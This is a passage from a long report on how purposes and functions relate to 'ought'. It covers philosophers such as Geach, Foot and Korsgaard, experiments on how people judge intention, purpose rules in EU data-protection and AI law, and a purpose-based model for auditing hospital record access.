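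It doesn't follow that "good" has one meaning for knives and another for stomachs. Geach compares it to "the square of". Squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it, but the phrase means the same both times, and given a number, its square is settled. Similarly, once we know what a knife is, it is settled what a good knife is like. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for can't say what a good one would be, but Geach thinks such a person doesn't really know what "hygrometer" means either. (It measures humidity.)

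Geach was arguing against Oxford philosophers who thought that "good" is mainly used to commend things. A person can call someone a good burglar without commending him. The description would guide only someone who wanted a burglar, such as a commando leader picking men for a raid. Geach's account supports the linking premise in the watch argument by making it descriptive, so it doesn't turn the conclusion into advice.

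Geach also claims that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so, and that "event" is too empty a word to supply a standard. He considers it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a bad event, though he says it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him. This claim is harder to accept, because a person who says it is bad that anyone ever made thumbscrews doesn't mean that thumbscrews work badly. But the watch argument doesn't depend on it, since "watch" is not an empty word.

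### Nouns for people

MacIntyre wanted the argument to work for people as well. If a farmer gets the best yields in the district, has the best programme for renewing the soil and wins the prizes for dairy cattle, it follows that he is a good farmer. MacIntyre also borrowed an example from the logician Arthur Prior, in which we can infer from "He is a sea-captain" that "He ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do".

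Prior's inference works for other jobs too. If a man is a contract killer, he ought to do whatever a contract killer ought to do. "Ought" can refer to the standards of the trade, by which he ought to leave no witnesses, or to what he has real reason to do, which is to go to the police. The inference is valid on either reading and fails only if someone switches from the first to the second partway through.

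A good farmer can be a bad father, so judging a person by their roles produces a separate verdict for each one. To judge the person as a whole, MacIntyre needs "human being" to be a functional concept too. According to *After Virtue*, it was one in the tradition from Aristotle through the Middle Ages, because people in that tradition understood a human being as someone who fills a set of roles, such as citizen, soldier and servant of God. MacIntyre (2008) later regretted trying to minimize his metaphysical commitments in that book, and said he should have blamed the state of modern moral argument on the loss of the concept of a final cause. Vallicella doubts that human beings have a function beyond those they adopt or others assign them, though he considers the Aristotelian view still a contender.

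The British philosopher Philippa Foot tried to find a standard for human beings in the way they live, without any creator to assign it. Her book *Natural Goodness*, published in 2001, applies Geach's point about "good" to living things. Roughly, the argument is:

1. Each kind of living thing has a characteristic way of growing, keeping itself alive and reproducing.
2. Some features play a part in that way of life, as running fast does for deer.
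3. An individual that lacks such a feature is, to that extent, defective.
4. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another's promises, because they depend on help that they often can't compel.
5. So a person who breaks promises lightly is defective in the same sense as a slow deer.

Foot's claims about a kind can be true even when most of its members don't fit them. For example, she can say that cod eggs grow into cod, although nearly all the eggs die first. She can therefore call an individual defective even when most others of its kind are defective too.

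It is hard to decide which parts of a species' way of life count toward the standard. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs, and the females are then ready to mate with him sooner. This seems to play a part in how male lions reproduce, so by Foot's standard a lion that spared the cubs would be defective. If men had a similar habit, Foot would not want to call men who lacked it defective. She can reply that human good is wider than survival and reproduction, and she denies that people who choose to have no children are defective. But then somebody has to judge which human activities are worthwhile, and facts about the life of the species are no longer enough to set the standard.

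### Etiquette and morality

Even an uncontroversial standard may give nobody a reason to act, as Foot herself had argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which set out what people need to do to get something they want, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. Foot describes a traveller whom we advise to take a certain train because we think he is going home. We take the advice back if he turns out to be going elsewhere, but we don't take back a moral "should" merely because someone has no wish to comply.

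Foot observed that etiquette passes the same test. Someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should answer in the third person, and the rule still applies to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. These uses of "should" don't depend on anyone's desires. But etiquette has no "automatic reason-giving force", and a man might be right to say that he has no reason to do what it requires.

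Foot then asked what makes morality different. She found no good argument that a person who rejects morality must be irrational. Acting irrationally means defeating one's own purposes, she argued, and a person can reject morality without doing that. Such a person is guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency". Foot thought people could still be devoted to justice because they care about it, as the citizens of Leningrad were devoted to defending their city during the siege.

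In *Natural Goodness*, Foot changed her mind about morality and reasons, and treated regard for moral considerations as part of acting rationally. But whichever of her views of morality is correct, an "ought" can apply to people regardless of what they want and still give them no reason to do anything, as the "ought" of etiquette does.

*The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) distinguishes the "generic" or "merely formal" normativity of etiquette from "authoritative" or "robust" normativity. These correspond to what this report calls the standard-relative ought and the authoritative ought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* illustrates the difference with chess. There is a reason in chess to castle early, but it doesn't seem to have the same claim on our attention as the moral reason to be loyal to friends.

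It is much harder to explain what the extra authority consists in. If someone says that authoritative reasons are the ones that really matter, we can ask what makes them matter, and according to the encyclopedia a satisfying answer is hard to give, though not impossible. Some philosophers suspect that there is nothing to explain. Howard and Laskowski (2023) doubt that a special kind of normativity explains why driving drunk is serious and moving a pawn three spaces isn't. Finlay (2023) thinks that philosophers keep repeating the same moves for "ought", "value", "reasons" and other terms without making progress, because all these words are ambiguous in the same ways. He explains the difference between special and mundane normativity partly by the motivated perspective of the people who use the words.

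The fact that a thing has a purpose doesn't establish an authoritative ought, whether or not such oughts exist. The dispute over whether they exist therefore matters little to an argument from purpose.

We also can't tell which oughts are authoritative just by asking whether people made them up. Testini (2025) contrasts moral norms, which bind people whether or not their community recognises them, with social norms, which exist only because people recognise them. But social norms are sometimes authoritative too. A hospital's queueing rule is only a custom, but a visitor who pushes in front of people who have waited an hour may well be wronging them.

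### What a virus should do

The spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 helps the virus get into human cells. In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, Wentworth uses this example to warn against the word "should", since the protein should get the virus into cells in the teleological sense, but COVID-19 should "just" die out in the moral sense.

The spike protein meets the conditions for having a selected effect, since viruses whose spikes attached well to cells left more copies. A spike that can't attach is therefore malfunctioning. But nobody has any reason to help it attach, and people get vaccinated so that antibodies can block it first.

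Steve calls the protein's "should" a "pro tanto" one, then hesitates. Philosophers usually use that term for a real reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a lunch appointment gives you a reason to go, even if a friend's accident gives you a stronger reason not to. But the spike protein's function would give us no reason to help the virus into cells, even if the virus made nobody ill and we had no reason to keep it out. Steve's other suggestion, "supposed to", is better because it expresses a standard without suggesting that the standard is ethical.

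A commenter on the dialogue distinguishes three uses of "should". The engineer's use is teleological or mechanistic, the strategist's predicts what a system will do, and the preacher's is the one in debates about "is" and "ought". All three might come up in a meeting about an epidemic, where a virologist says that the virus's spike protein should attach to a particular receptor, a forecaster says that cases should peak in January, and a health official says that people with a cough should stay at home.

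If cases peak in March instead, the error is in the forecast, as it was with the robot's four other choices. The strategist's "should" is easy to confuse with the engineer's, especially when we infer a goal from behaviour. The commenter would like a different word for each use, but had found no concise way to distinguish the engineer's use from the strategist's.

### What duty and blame require

Suppose that a hospital lift keeps sticking between floors. It is for carrying people between floors and does so badly, so it is a bad lift. To conclude that the manager ought to have it mended, we need at least two more premises:

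1. The lift is failing to do what it is for.
2. There is good reason for the manager to get it to do what it is for.
3. The manager can do this, and has no stronger reason to do something else.
4. So the manager ought to get it to do what it is for.

The conclusion contains an authoritative ought because the premise about good reason already contains one. That premise is true of the lift because patients need to reach the wards. It is false of a rusted thumbscrew, although the thumbscrew is failing just as badly. A thing's purpose determines what would count as mending it, but not whether anyone ought to mend it.

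Geach held that the only relevant answer to "Why should I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. On that view, the manager ought to mend the lift only if the manager wants patients to reach the wards. The manager could then escape the conclusion by ceasing to want this, just as the instrumental requirement allows the poisoner to give up the aim of poisoning the aunt. People who think the manager ought to mend the lift whatever the manager wants are relying on a reason that comes from the patients.

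A duty to mend the lift requires more than a fault. The manager has that duty because they accepted the job, while a visitor who happens to be a lift engineer may have good reason to help but has no duty to. Similarly, a watchmaker has a duty to repair a new watch because they sold it. The manager is to blame only if they also knew about the fault, or were careless in not knowing, and were able to act. If the manager has reported the lift every week and the board has refused to pay for repairs, the lift is just as bad but the manager isn't to blame. The blaming reading of Beer's slogan is mistaken because it tries to infer duty and blame from the results alone.

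In everyday life people leave the premise about good reason unstated, usually without harm. They make most tools because somebody needs them, so when a kettle breaks, someone nearly always has a reason to want it working. In such cases, a thing's purpose is decent evidence that there is a reason to want it to work. It is much weaker evidence when the people who gave the thing its purpose wanted something bad, or when nobody gave it the purpose, as with the virus.

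### Aims that nobody can give up

The most ambitious opposing view is that some purposes bind people, because nobody can act without having them. Geach suggested an early version. He supposed he had proved that adultery is a bad human act, and asked why this should deter someone who was planning it. He answered that a person can avoid choosing watches or burglars but "cannot fail to be choosing" how to act, so everybody has a use for the information that a way of acting is bad.

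Christine Korsgaard has developed this idea much further. One of her examples is a house. A house is for shelter, and one with a leaking roof is defective by a standard that comes with being a house. A builder who doesn't care at all whether people can shelter in the result isn't building a house. Korsgaard thinks that action has standards of this sort too. To act, as opposed to merely being pushed about by one's impulses, is to make oneself the author of what one does. In outline:

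1. An action must be something the agent does for a reason.
2. Doing something for a reason means following norms that any rational agent could accept.
3. Human beings can't avoid acting.
4. So they can't avoid being subject to those norms.

If this works, the norms have authority over everyone, and no further premise about what people want is necessary.

One difficulty is explaining how anyone could act badly. If something that violates the norms of action isn't an action, then nobody can violate those norms by acting. In the dialogue about the hammer, Steve recalls a lecture in which the philosopher Peter Railton described an old computer version of solitaire that snapped a card back if the player tried to put it in the wrong place. As Steve remembers it, Railton's point was that a rule nobody can break isn't really a norm. Korsgaard can answer, as MacIntyre's defender did about the watch,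 that something can do badly what actions are for and still be an action, just as a leaky house is still a house.

David Enoch made a different objection in 2006. Even if Korsgaard is right about what it takes to be an agent, he argues, someone could be happy to be a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but lacks the aim that Korsgaard thinks is essential to agency. Other people may refuse to call what the shmagent does "action", but the shmagent can ask why that matters. Chess players aim at checkmate, and someone who moves the pieces only to make pretty patterns may not be playing chess. But this person has no reason to attack the king unless they have a reason to play chess. Enoch concludes that we would also need a reason to be agents, which we can't get from the nature of agency.

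Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency differs from chess. A person can stop playing chess and ask, from outside the game, whether it is worth playing. But someone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is something agents do, so the shmagent cannot ask the question from outside agency. Even a decision to give up agency for good would be an exercise of it.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to argue the matter out, but Enoch answered that being unable to escape an aim isn't the same as having a reason to pursue it. A player trapped in a chess game forever could still wonder why checkmate matters. Foot's discussion of etiquette supports Enoch. The rules of etiquette apply even to people who don't care about them, but that doesn't give the rules authority. The encyclopedia adds that calling an aim non-optional may already be a normative claim, in which case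 the account assumes some of what it is meant to explain.

Much also depends on which aim agents are supposed to share, because the more an aim would require of people, the harder it is to show that everyone has it. David Velleman argued that agents aim to know what they are doing, just as belief aims at truth. Agents in general plausibly have something like this aim, but a careful burglar fulfils it. Korsgaard's norms would rule out burglary if she is right that they require principles every rational agent could accept, but it is much less plausible that burglars can't act without aiming to satisfy such principles.

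Even a successful argument of this kind would apply only to agents, so it wouldn't give anyone a reason to help a watch, a heart or a virus fulfil its purpose. If List and Pettit are right that some groups are agents, the argument might apply to a legislature. But the legislature would then be bound by whatever binds agents in general, not by the purpose its founders had in mind.

Korsgaard deals with more particular purposes through what she calls practical identity, the features of themselves that people value. According to the encyclopedia, a parent who values being a parent has reason to do what parents are meant to do. A gangster who values being a gangster doesn't get reasons in the same way, because on her account an identity gives someone reasons only if it is compatible with everybody else's. This restriction is sensible, but it means that a role's purpose alone doesn't bind the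 person who fills the role.

### How people mix the two oughts

Psychologists have found that people move from function to "ought" when they think about nature. In 2022 Emily Foster-Hanson and Tania Lombrozo published four studies, with 591 participants, on why people who know that most zebras have stripes also tend to judge that zebras should have them. People often explained a common feature by its function, such as camouflage, and believing in the function made them more inclined to think that members of the species ought to have the feature. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo conclude that the function gives people a goal against which to evaluate the animal. The resulting "ought" is standard-relative, and it is reasonable to infer it from the function. The studies concerned animals and plants, so they don't establish that people would move as readily from a function to a duty.

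A purpose can apparently provide a standard without explaining anything. Joo, Yousif and Knobe separated purpose from explanation in four experiments, using objects designed for one purpose but now widely used for another. If people think about institutions the same way, they may still believe that a city's police force is for protecting the public even after a historian shows that the city founded it to break strikes.

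People's judgements also run the other way, from what is bad to what someone did intentionally. In 2003 Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president proposes a programme that will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants only to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, the programme helps the environment and the chairman cares just as little. Only 23 per cent of those who read it said he helped the environment intentionally.

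Knobe got a similar result from 42 other people with a story about an army lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill, knowing that this will move them into enemy fire in one version and out of it in the other. The figures were 77 per cent for the first version and 30 per cent for the second. The samples were small and came from one city, but the effect has replicated well. In *Many Labs 2*, a replication project published in 2018, nearly 8,000 people in many countries read the chairman story, and the two versions differed by about 1.75 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment.

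Researchers disagree about what causes it, but moral disapproval can't be the whole explanation. Edouard Machery told people about a man who orders a large drink and doesn't care about anything else. In one version, the man learns that the drink comes in a free souvenir cup, and 45 per cent said that he got the cup intentionally. In the other, he learns that the drink now costs a dollar more, and 95 per cent said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, although paying it isn't wrong. Machery thinks people count a side effect as intentional when they see it as a drawback that someone accepts to get a benefit.

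Another of Knobe's stories is set in Nazi Germany, where a law requires companies to help identify people for the concentration camps. The head of a company reorganises it to make more money. He knows this will break the law and doesn't care. In this version, 81 per cent said he broke the law intentionally. When the reorganisation happened to comply with the law instead, only 30 per cent said he complied intentionally. Presumably hardly any of them thought he ought to obey the law. Breaking a standard seems to have been enough for them to call the act intentional, even if they thought nobody should follow that standard.

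Participants in these experiments judged whether someone had acted intentionally, not what his purpose was, and the chairman's purpose in both versions is profit. Still, the distinction matters in arguments about institutions. A critic who thinks a result is bad may for that reason call it intentional and then cite the intention as grounds for blame, which counts the badness of the result twice.

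*From artifacts to human lives*, by Prinzing and Knobe, provides more direct evidence about purpose, from studies with 3,430 participants. Besides original design and present use, the experimenters varied how well a thing achieved a goal and whether the goal was morally good. Both affected whether people said the goal was the thing's purpose, for artefacts, institutions, animals, body parts, sacred objects and human lives. The stories were short and invented, and averages across thousands of people don't show how any one person reasons. But if people decide what a thing is for partly by asking what it would be good for it to do, they can't also use its purpose as independent evidence of what it ought to do. For example, two councillors may disagree about what the police are for because they disagree about whether the police should put more effort into preventing burglary or into calming family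 quarrels.

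## Purposes fixed in law and in formal rules

Regulators can often hold a company to the purpose for which it collected someone's address, because lawmakers decided in advance who sets the purpose, how they must state it and what counts as a breach. By contrast, two councillors may never agree on what the police are for.

### Purpose limitation

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then process the data in a way incompatible with them. Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation. The GDPR places the duty on the "controller", meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, so identifying the purpose doesn't require choosing between the founder's intention and the staff's.

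Suppose a hospital collects patients' phone numbers to remind them about appointments. It must describe this purpose specifically enough for someone to check later whether a given text message fits it. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, explained how specific a purpose has to be in its Opinion 03/2013, on an earlier law with nearly the same wording. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), companies should avoid "marketing", "IT-security" and "further research" as descriptions, and should break general purposes into "sub-purposes". If the hospital had written "further research", it could have given the numbers to almost anyone running a survey. Such a purpose has much the same defect as Beer's slogan, because hardly anything the hospital did with the numbers would depart from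 it.

A purpose can be specified and explicit and still be bad. For example, a gang could keep a list of elderly people with the written purpose of selling them fake roof repairs. The word "legitimate" excludes such purposes, but PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions* describes legitimacy as a fuzzy concept that the GDPR doesn't define. The Working Party took it to mean that a purpose must accord with the law in the broadest sense, so the standard for judging the purpose comes from the rest of the law.

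### New uses for old data

The rule doesn't forbid every new use. In a press release about its opinion, the Article 29 Working Party (2013) described purpose limitation as a balance between predictability and "the pragmatic need for flexibility". If the person hasn't consented to the new use and no law provides for it, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the controller to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
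- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, since health records, for example, need more protection than shoe sizes
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption.

These factors are to be weighed without a formula. Thomas Helbing's *Purpose Limitation (Article 5(1)(b) GDPR)* links context to what people could expect when they handed over their data. Patients who gave the hospital their phone numbers would probably expect a text about a cancelled clinic, but not one from a company selling hearing aids.

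Article 5(1)(b) also has an exception, which the Carter Center reproduces in full. Further processing for public archives, scientific or historical research, or statistics doesn't count as incompatible if the controller provides suitable safeguards. The exception favours research as a later use of data, even though "further research" is too vague as a reason for collecting it. In December 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the DSB (2025), described a proposal that could also widen the exception by removing the compatibility test in certain cases.

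A Hungarian case shows how a new use of data can pass the test. The internet provider Digi copied its customers' data into a test database to fix a fault, and didn't delete the copy afterwards. In *Case C-77/21* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may make such a copy if doing so is compatible with its original purpose, and left the Hungarian court to apply the criteria. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, that court accepted that Digi could add a further purpose to its original one, which was to conclude and perform contracts with subscribers. The two purposes are closely linked, because subscribers can't get a reliable service from a company with a broken database. But this link justifies the copy only while Digi is using it to fix the fault, and a separate GDPR rule limits how long a company may keep data.

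In August 2026 the Austrian Supreme Court ruled against a new use of personal data. Address publishers had collected people's details for postal advertising and sold them to CRIF, a credit reference agency. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), an account by a privacy campaign group that is suing CRIF, reports that the court found a breach of purpose limitation. A credit agency may not collect personal data from a publisher that processes it for marketing. This result is unsurprising given the factors in Article 6(4), since someone whose address is on a mailing list may expect unwanted catalogues but would not expect the list to be used in deciding whether they can get a phone contract.

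*Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (heise online, 2026) reports that the court rejected only the trade in addresses, and that credit agencies in Austria may score people even without real information about how they pay their bills. Purpose limitation concerns whether a use fits the purpose for which someone collected the data, so a foolish use can satisfy it. The scoring might still seem worse than the address trade, since a person could lose a contract because of a guess.

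### Intended purpose

Product law uses a declared purpose to decide which rules apply to an object. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a device's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer describes in its materials, including the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer therefore sets the purpose, but it can't rely on a manual that says a wristband is "for relaxation only" if its advertisements say the wristband detects heart disease.

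In 2012, under an earlier medical-device law, the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The case concerned equipment sold by BioSemi that records electrical activity in the brain. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that this was a medical device and that BioSemi needed to certify it as one. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. Under the court's ruling, the equipment does not count as a medical device just because a neurologist could use it to diagnose epilepsy.

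The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines the intended purpose of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. If it sells a program for ranking job applicants, the program will normally count as high-risk, and the provider must meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. A program for ranking recipes could use much the same code without having to meet any of these requirements.

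artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of proper use. The law can thus hold providers responsible for a result they foresaw, or should have foreseen, without treating it as intended.

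The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the definition of intended purpose and used it to decide which components have a safety function. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are safety components of a product such as a lift. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that predicts when a lift will be busy, so that people wait less, has no such function. But the amendment also classes a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The lift software would therefore be a safety component if a fault in it could open the doors onto an empty shaft, even though the provider intended it only for convenience.

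### Systems without a particular purpose

A definition based on one intended use suits a program that ranks job applicants better than it suits a general chatbot. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces the concept to product safety law and finds that it fits poorly with systems such as ChatGPT, which lack a single aim. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* reports that Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thinks a provider could argue that it didn't design its system for a high-risk use, which is different from failing to prevent that use. A provider whose own documentation mentions the high-risk use could not make this argument.

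Savova's distinction is sound, but it may be hard to apply to a company that advertises its chatbot as able to help with anything at work. Sales materials count as evidence of intended purpose, and "anything at work" includes ranking job applicants.

The AI Act avoids the difficulty partly by regulating general-purpose models without reference to any particular use. Their providers have their own duties, such as documenting the model for companies that build on it. As adopted in 2024, the Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever the model is for.

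Responsibility for a system's purpose can also pass from one company to another. If a recruitment agency takes a general chatbot and sells it as a tool for ranking applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then give the agency documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified in the system's documents that nobody is to turn the system into a high-risk one.

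The 2026 amendment treats some harms more strictly. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition applies to someone who puts a system on the market in either of two cases:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

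The amendment's ban applies to users only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A user who asks for a landscape and accidentally gets an indecent picture hasn't broken it. The seller of a general image generator can't avoid the ban by labelling the product "for landscapes". Nobody has to decide what the generator's real purpose is, because the amendment sets a separate condition for each person's conduct.

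### When an action is for a purpose

A written purpose provides a standard, but someone still has to determine what a particular action was for, and courts often infer this from the circumstances. People in the EU have a right to ask a company for the data it holds on them. Mondaq's *Weaponising access rights* reports that the EU's Court of Justice has allowed companies to refuse even a first request if they can show that the person making it had an abusive intention, such as creating grounds for a compensation claim. Relevant circumstances include how soon after providing the data the person made the request.

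Hospitals have too many records for a judge to consider each access in this way, so they want software to do it. Much of that software does not check why someone is opening a record. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) notes that purpose-aware policies usually treat purposes as "atomic identifiers", or bare labels. If a record is labelled "treatment", the computer checks that the person opening it has selected "treatment" from a menu, which a porter who wants to read about his neighbour can also do.

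*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Its main example comes from American hospitals, where the HIPAA privacy rules allow staff to use medical records without the patient's written authorisation only for certain purposes, including treatment.

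They model the doctor's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent choices whose results are uncertain. It has five parts:

- states, such as "X-ray taken, problem not clear"
- actions, such as taking an X-ray, sending it to a specialist or making a diagnosis
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- a reward for each action in each state, measuring how well it serves the purpose
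- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A strategy σ specifies an action for every state. Its value V, starting from state q, is:

V(σ, q) = r(q, a) + γ × Σ t(q′) V(σ, q′), where a = σ(q)

Here r(q, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and t(q′) is the probability that a leads to state q′. The sum is over all possible next states. If r measures the quality of treatment, a doctor who plans only for treatment will follow a strategy that maximizes V.

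In the example, a doctor takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice he owns, which has a special technique for reading X-rays. He says he sent the record for treatment, but the hospital's auditor suspects he sent it for profit. In the auditor's model, the X-ray shows the problem clearly 90 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the practice has an 80 per cent chance of finding the problem. Reaching a diagnosis is worth 12 points.

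Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent it anyway. If γ is 0.9, diagnosing straight after the X-ray is worth 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 points. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step, so it is worth only 12 × 0.9² = 9.72. No optimal plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray, so the auditor concludes that the doctor broke the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was optimal, and the auditor finds no violation even if the practice then fails to make a diagnosis. An action can therefore be for a purpose that it doesn't achieve.

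Discounting doesn't exclude every pointless action. Sending the record after the doctor has made the diagnosis delays nothing, so discounting doesn't penalize it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore also exclude any optimal strategy that would do just as well with some of its actions left out. Requiring each action to be necessary for the purpose, which they also considered, would be too strict. If either of two specialists could read the X-ray, sending it to the first is still for the diagnosis, even though it isn't necessary.

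Their program automates the audit. It first looks for actions that were worth no more than doing nothing. It then calculates the best score anyone could get and the best score for someone who has to take the logged actions. If the second score is lower, no optimal plan could have produced the log. The program only checks whether the permitted purpose could explain the doctor's behaviour, which is much easier than finding the goal that best explains it.

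### What the audit misses

What the audit can prove depends on the rule. Hospital staff may use records *only for* certain purposes, whereas Yahoo promised *not* to use the content of people's emails for marketing. If the log fits no optimal plan for the purpose named in the rule, the auditor has proved a violation of a rule like the hospital's, or compliance with one like Yahoo's. If the log does fit such a plan, the auditor has proved neither violation nor compliance, because the same actions may also fit a plan for another purpose.

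The doctor who sends an unclear X-ray to his own practice may be thinking only of his fee. Tschantz and colleagues go further and say that his whole strategy could be optimal for both profit and treatment, but this seems wrong given their figures. They suppose that a referral earns 9 points of profit whether or not the X-ray was clear, so a doctor who planned only for profit would refer patients with clear X-rays too. An auditor who checked enough patients would catch him. The audit can't catch a doctor who wants the money but refers only patients who need it.

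Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone complied with an only-for rule. They think this matters little, because a person whose log passes is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is fair enough for the patient with the unclear X-ray, but it is less reassuring when the harm happens outside the log. If the log covers only what staff do on the computer, it will show nothing wrong when a nurse opens a record because a patient needs a drug and then tells the patient's employer what she read.

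An honest person can also fail the audit. A nervous junior doctor who sends a clear X-ray for a second opinion is trying to treat the patient, but not in the best way according to the model. To infer a forbidden purpose from a poor choice, the auditor must assume that the doctor plans well.

The verdict also depends on the auditor's figures. Suppose a second opinion on a clear X-ray raises the value of the diagnosis from 12 points to 13. With γ at 0.9, sending the X-ray is worth 10.53 points and diagnosing at once is worth 10.8, so sending it is still a violation. With γ at 0.95, sending it is worth 11.73 and diagnosing at once 11.4, so the doctor should have sent it. Two auditors with the same log could therefore disagree because one gives delay slightly more weight. They can see exactly where they disagree, though, and a hospital can settle the matter by publishing one model for everyone.

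Mixed motives are harder to handle because most people have several purposes at once, and a single plan may include different actions for different purposes. Tschantz and colleagues can extend their definition to some of these cases, but they think a full treatment would need a better understanding of how people plan.

### Who writes the purpose

Laws and formal rules achieve agreement by letting somebody declare the purpose, and that person usually has an interest in which purpose is declared. BioSemi avoided having to certify its equipment as a medical device this way, and a chatbot company can avoid helping the firms that adapt its product, though neither has to be lying. A company may also carefully specify six purposes for collecting data, when the last one funds the other five. The declaration doesn't have to mention which purpose the company cares about most, which is often what people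 want to know when they ask what a business is really for.

The consequences of a breach come from legislation. Under the GDPR, a company that violates purpose limitation risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A woman who collects her relatives' addresses for Christmas cards and then uses them to invite everyone to a party has changed the purpose just as clearly, but she has broken no rule because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities.

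There can be very good reasons for a law against using records for new purposes. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion in population registers for ordinary administration, and the German occupiers later used the registers to help find Jews. Such a law would have been worth having if anyone could have enforced it. But a written purpose can serve occupiers just as well. A clerk who altered a card to hide a neighbour was right to do so, even though he was defeating the purpose the authorities had by then given the register.

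## Whether to keep, split or replace the word

People arguing about the purpose of a police force usually have no legal definition of "purpose" to consult, as a hospital does when it has to write down why it collects phone numbers. They can try to say what they mean without the word, agree to use it in only one sense, or give each sense its own name.

### Banning the word

In *Taboo Your Words*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) advises people in philosophical difficulties to try thinking without the troublesome word or any short synonym for it. In his main example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When neither may say "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations and Barry says that it causes no experience of hearing, and these two claims are compatible.

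Banning a word can also expose a disagreement that the shared word was hiding. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that "artificial intelligence" would arrive within thirty years, but that their expectations would turn out to be quite different if they had to describe them.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turns the same idea into a test. Roughly, a dispute is verbal if people disagree about a sentence only because they disagree about what a word in it means. To find out whether a dispute is of this kind:

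1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the people still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original one, and must not itself be verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably was.

One disagreement is part of another, roughly, if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the other too.

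Chalmers also has a version for questions of the form "What is X?", the subscript gambit. If one person says that freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and see whether they disagree about either. A subscript does no harm if it abbreviates a description that both people have already given, although Yudkowsky's warning against inventing a new word to replace the banned one seems to rule it out. Replacing "purpose" with a phrase like the police force's "true calling" does cause trouble, because there is no such description behind it.

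### Two councillors and a police force

Suppose Dora and Emil sit on a city council. Dora says the purpose of the city's police force is to prevent crime. Emil says it is to keep the peace, by which he means calming family quarrels, finding missing people and looking after drunks. The chair bans the words "purpose", "function", "role", "mission" and "what the police are for".

Dora now says that the city set up the force in 1870 to prevent burglary. Emil says that officers spend 70% of their time on quarrels, missing people and drunks. Neither disputes the other's claim, because Emil has read the founding charter and Dora has seen the timesheets. The force's purpose₁, what its founders intended, is to prevent crime. Its purpose₂, its regular effect, is to keep the peace. If the councillors had nothing to add, their dispute would have been wholly verbal.

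The city has money for ten more officers. Dora says they should work on burglaries, and Emil says they should work on family quarrels. If the two had agreed about what the new officers should do, they would probably have stopped arguing about what the police are for. By Chalmers's test, then, their disagreement about the new officers was part of the original dispute.

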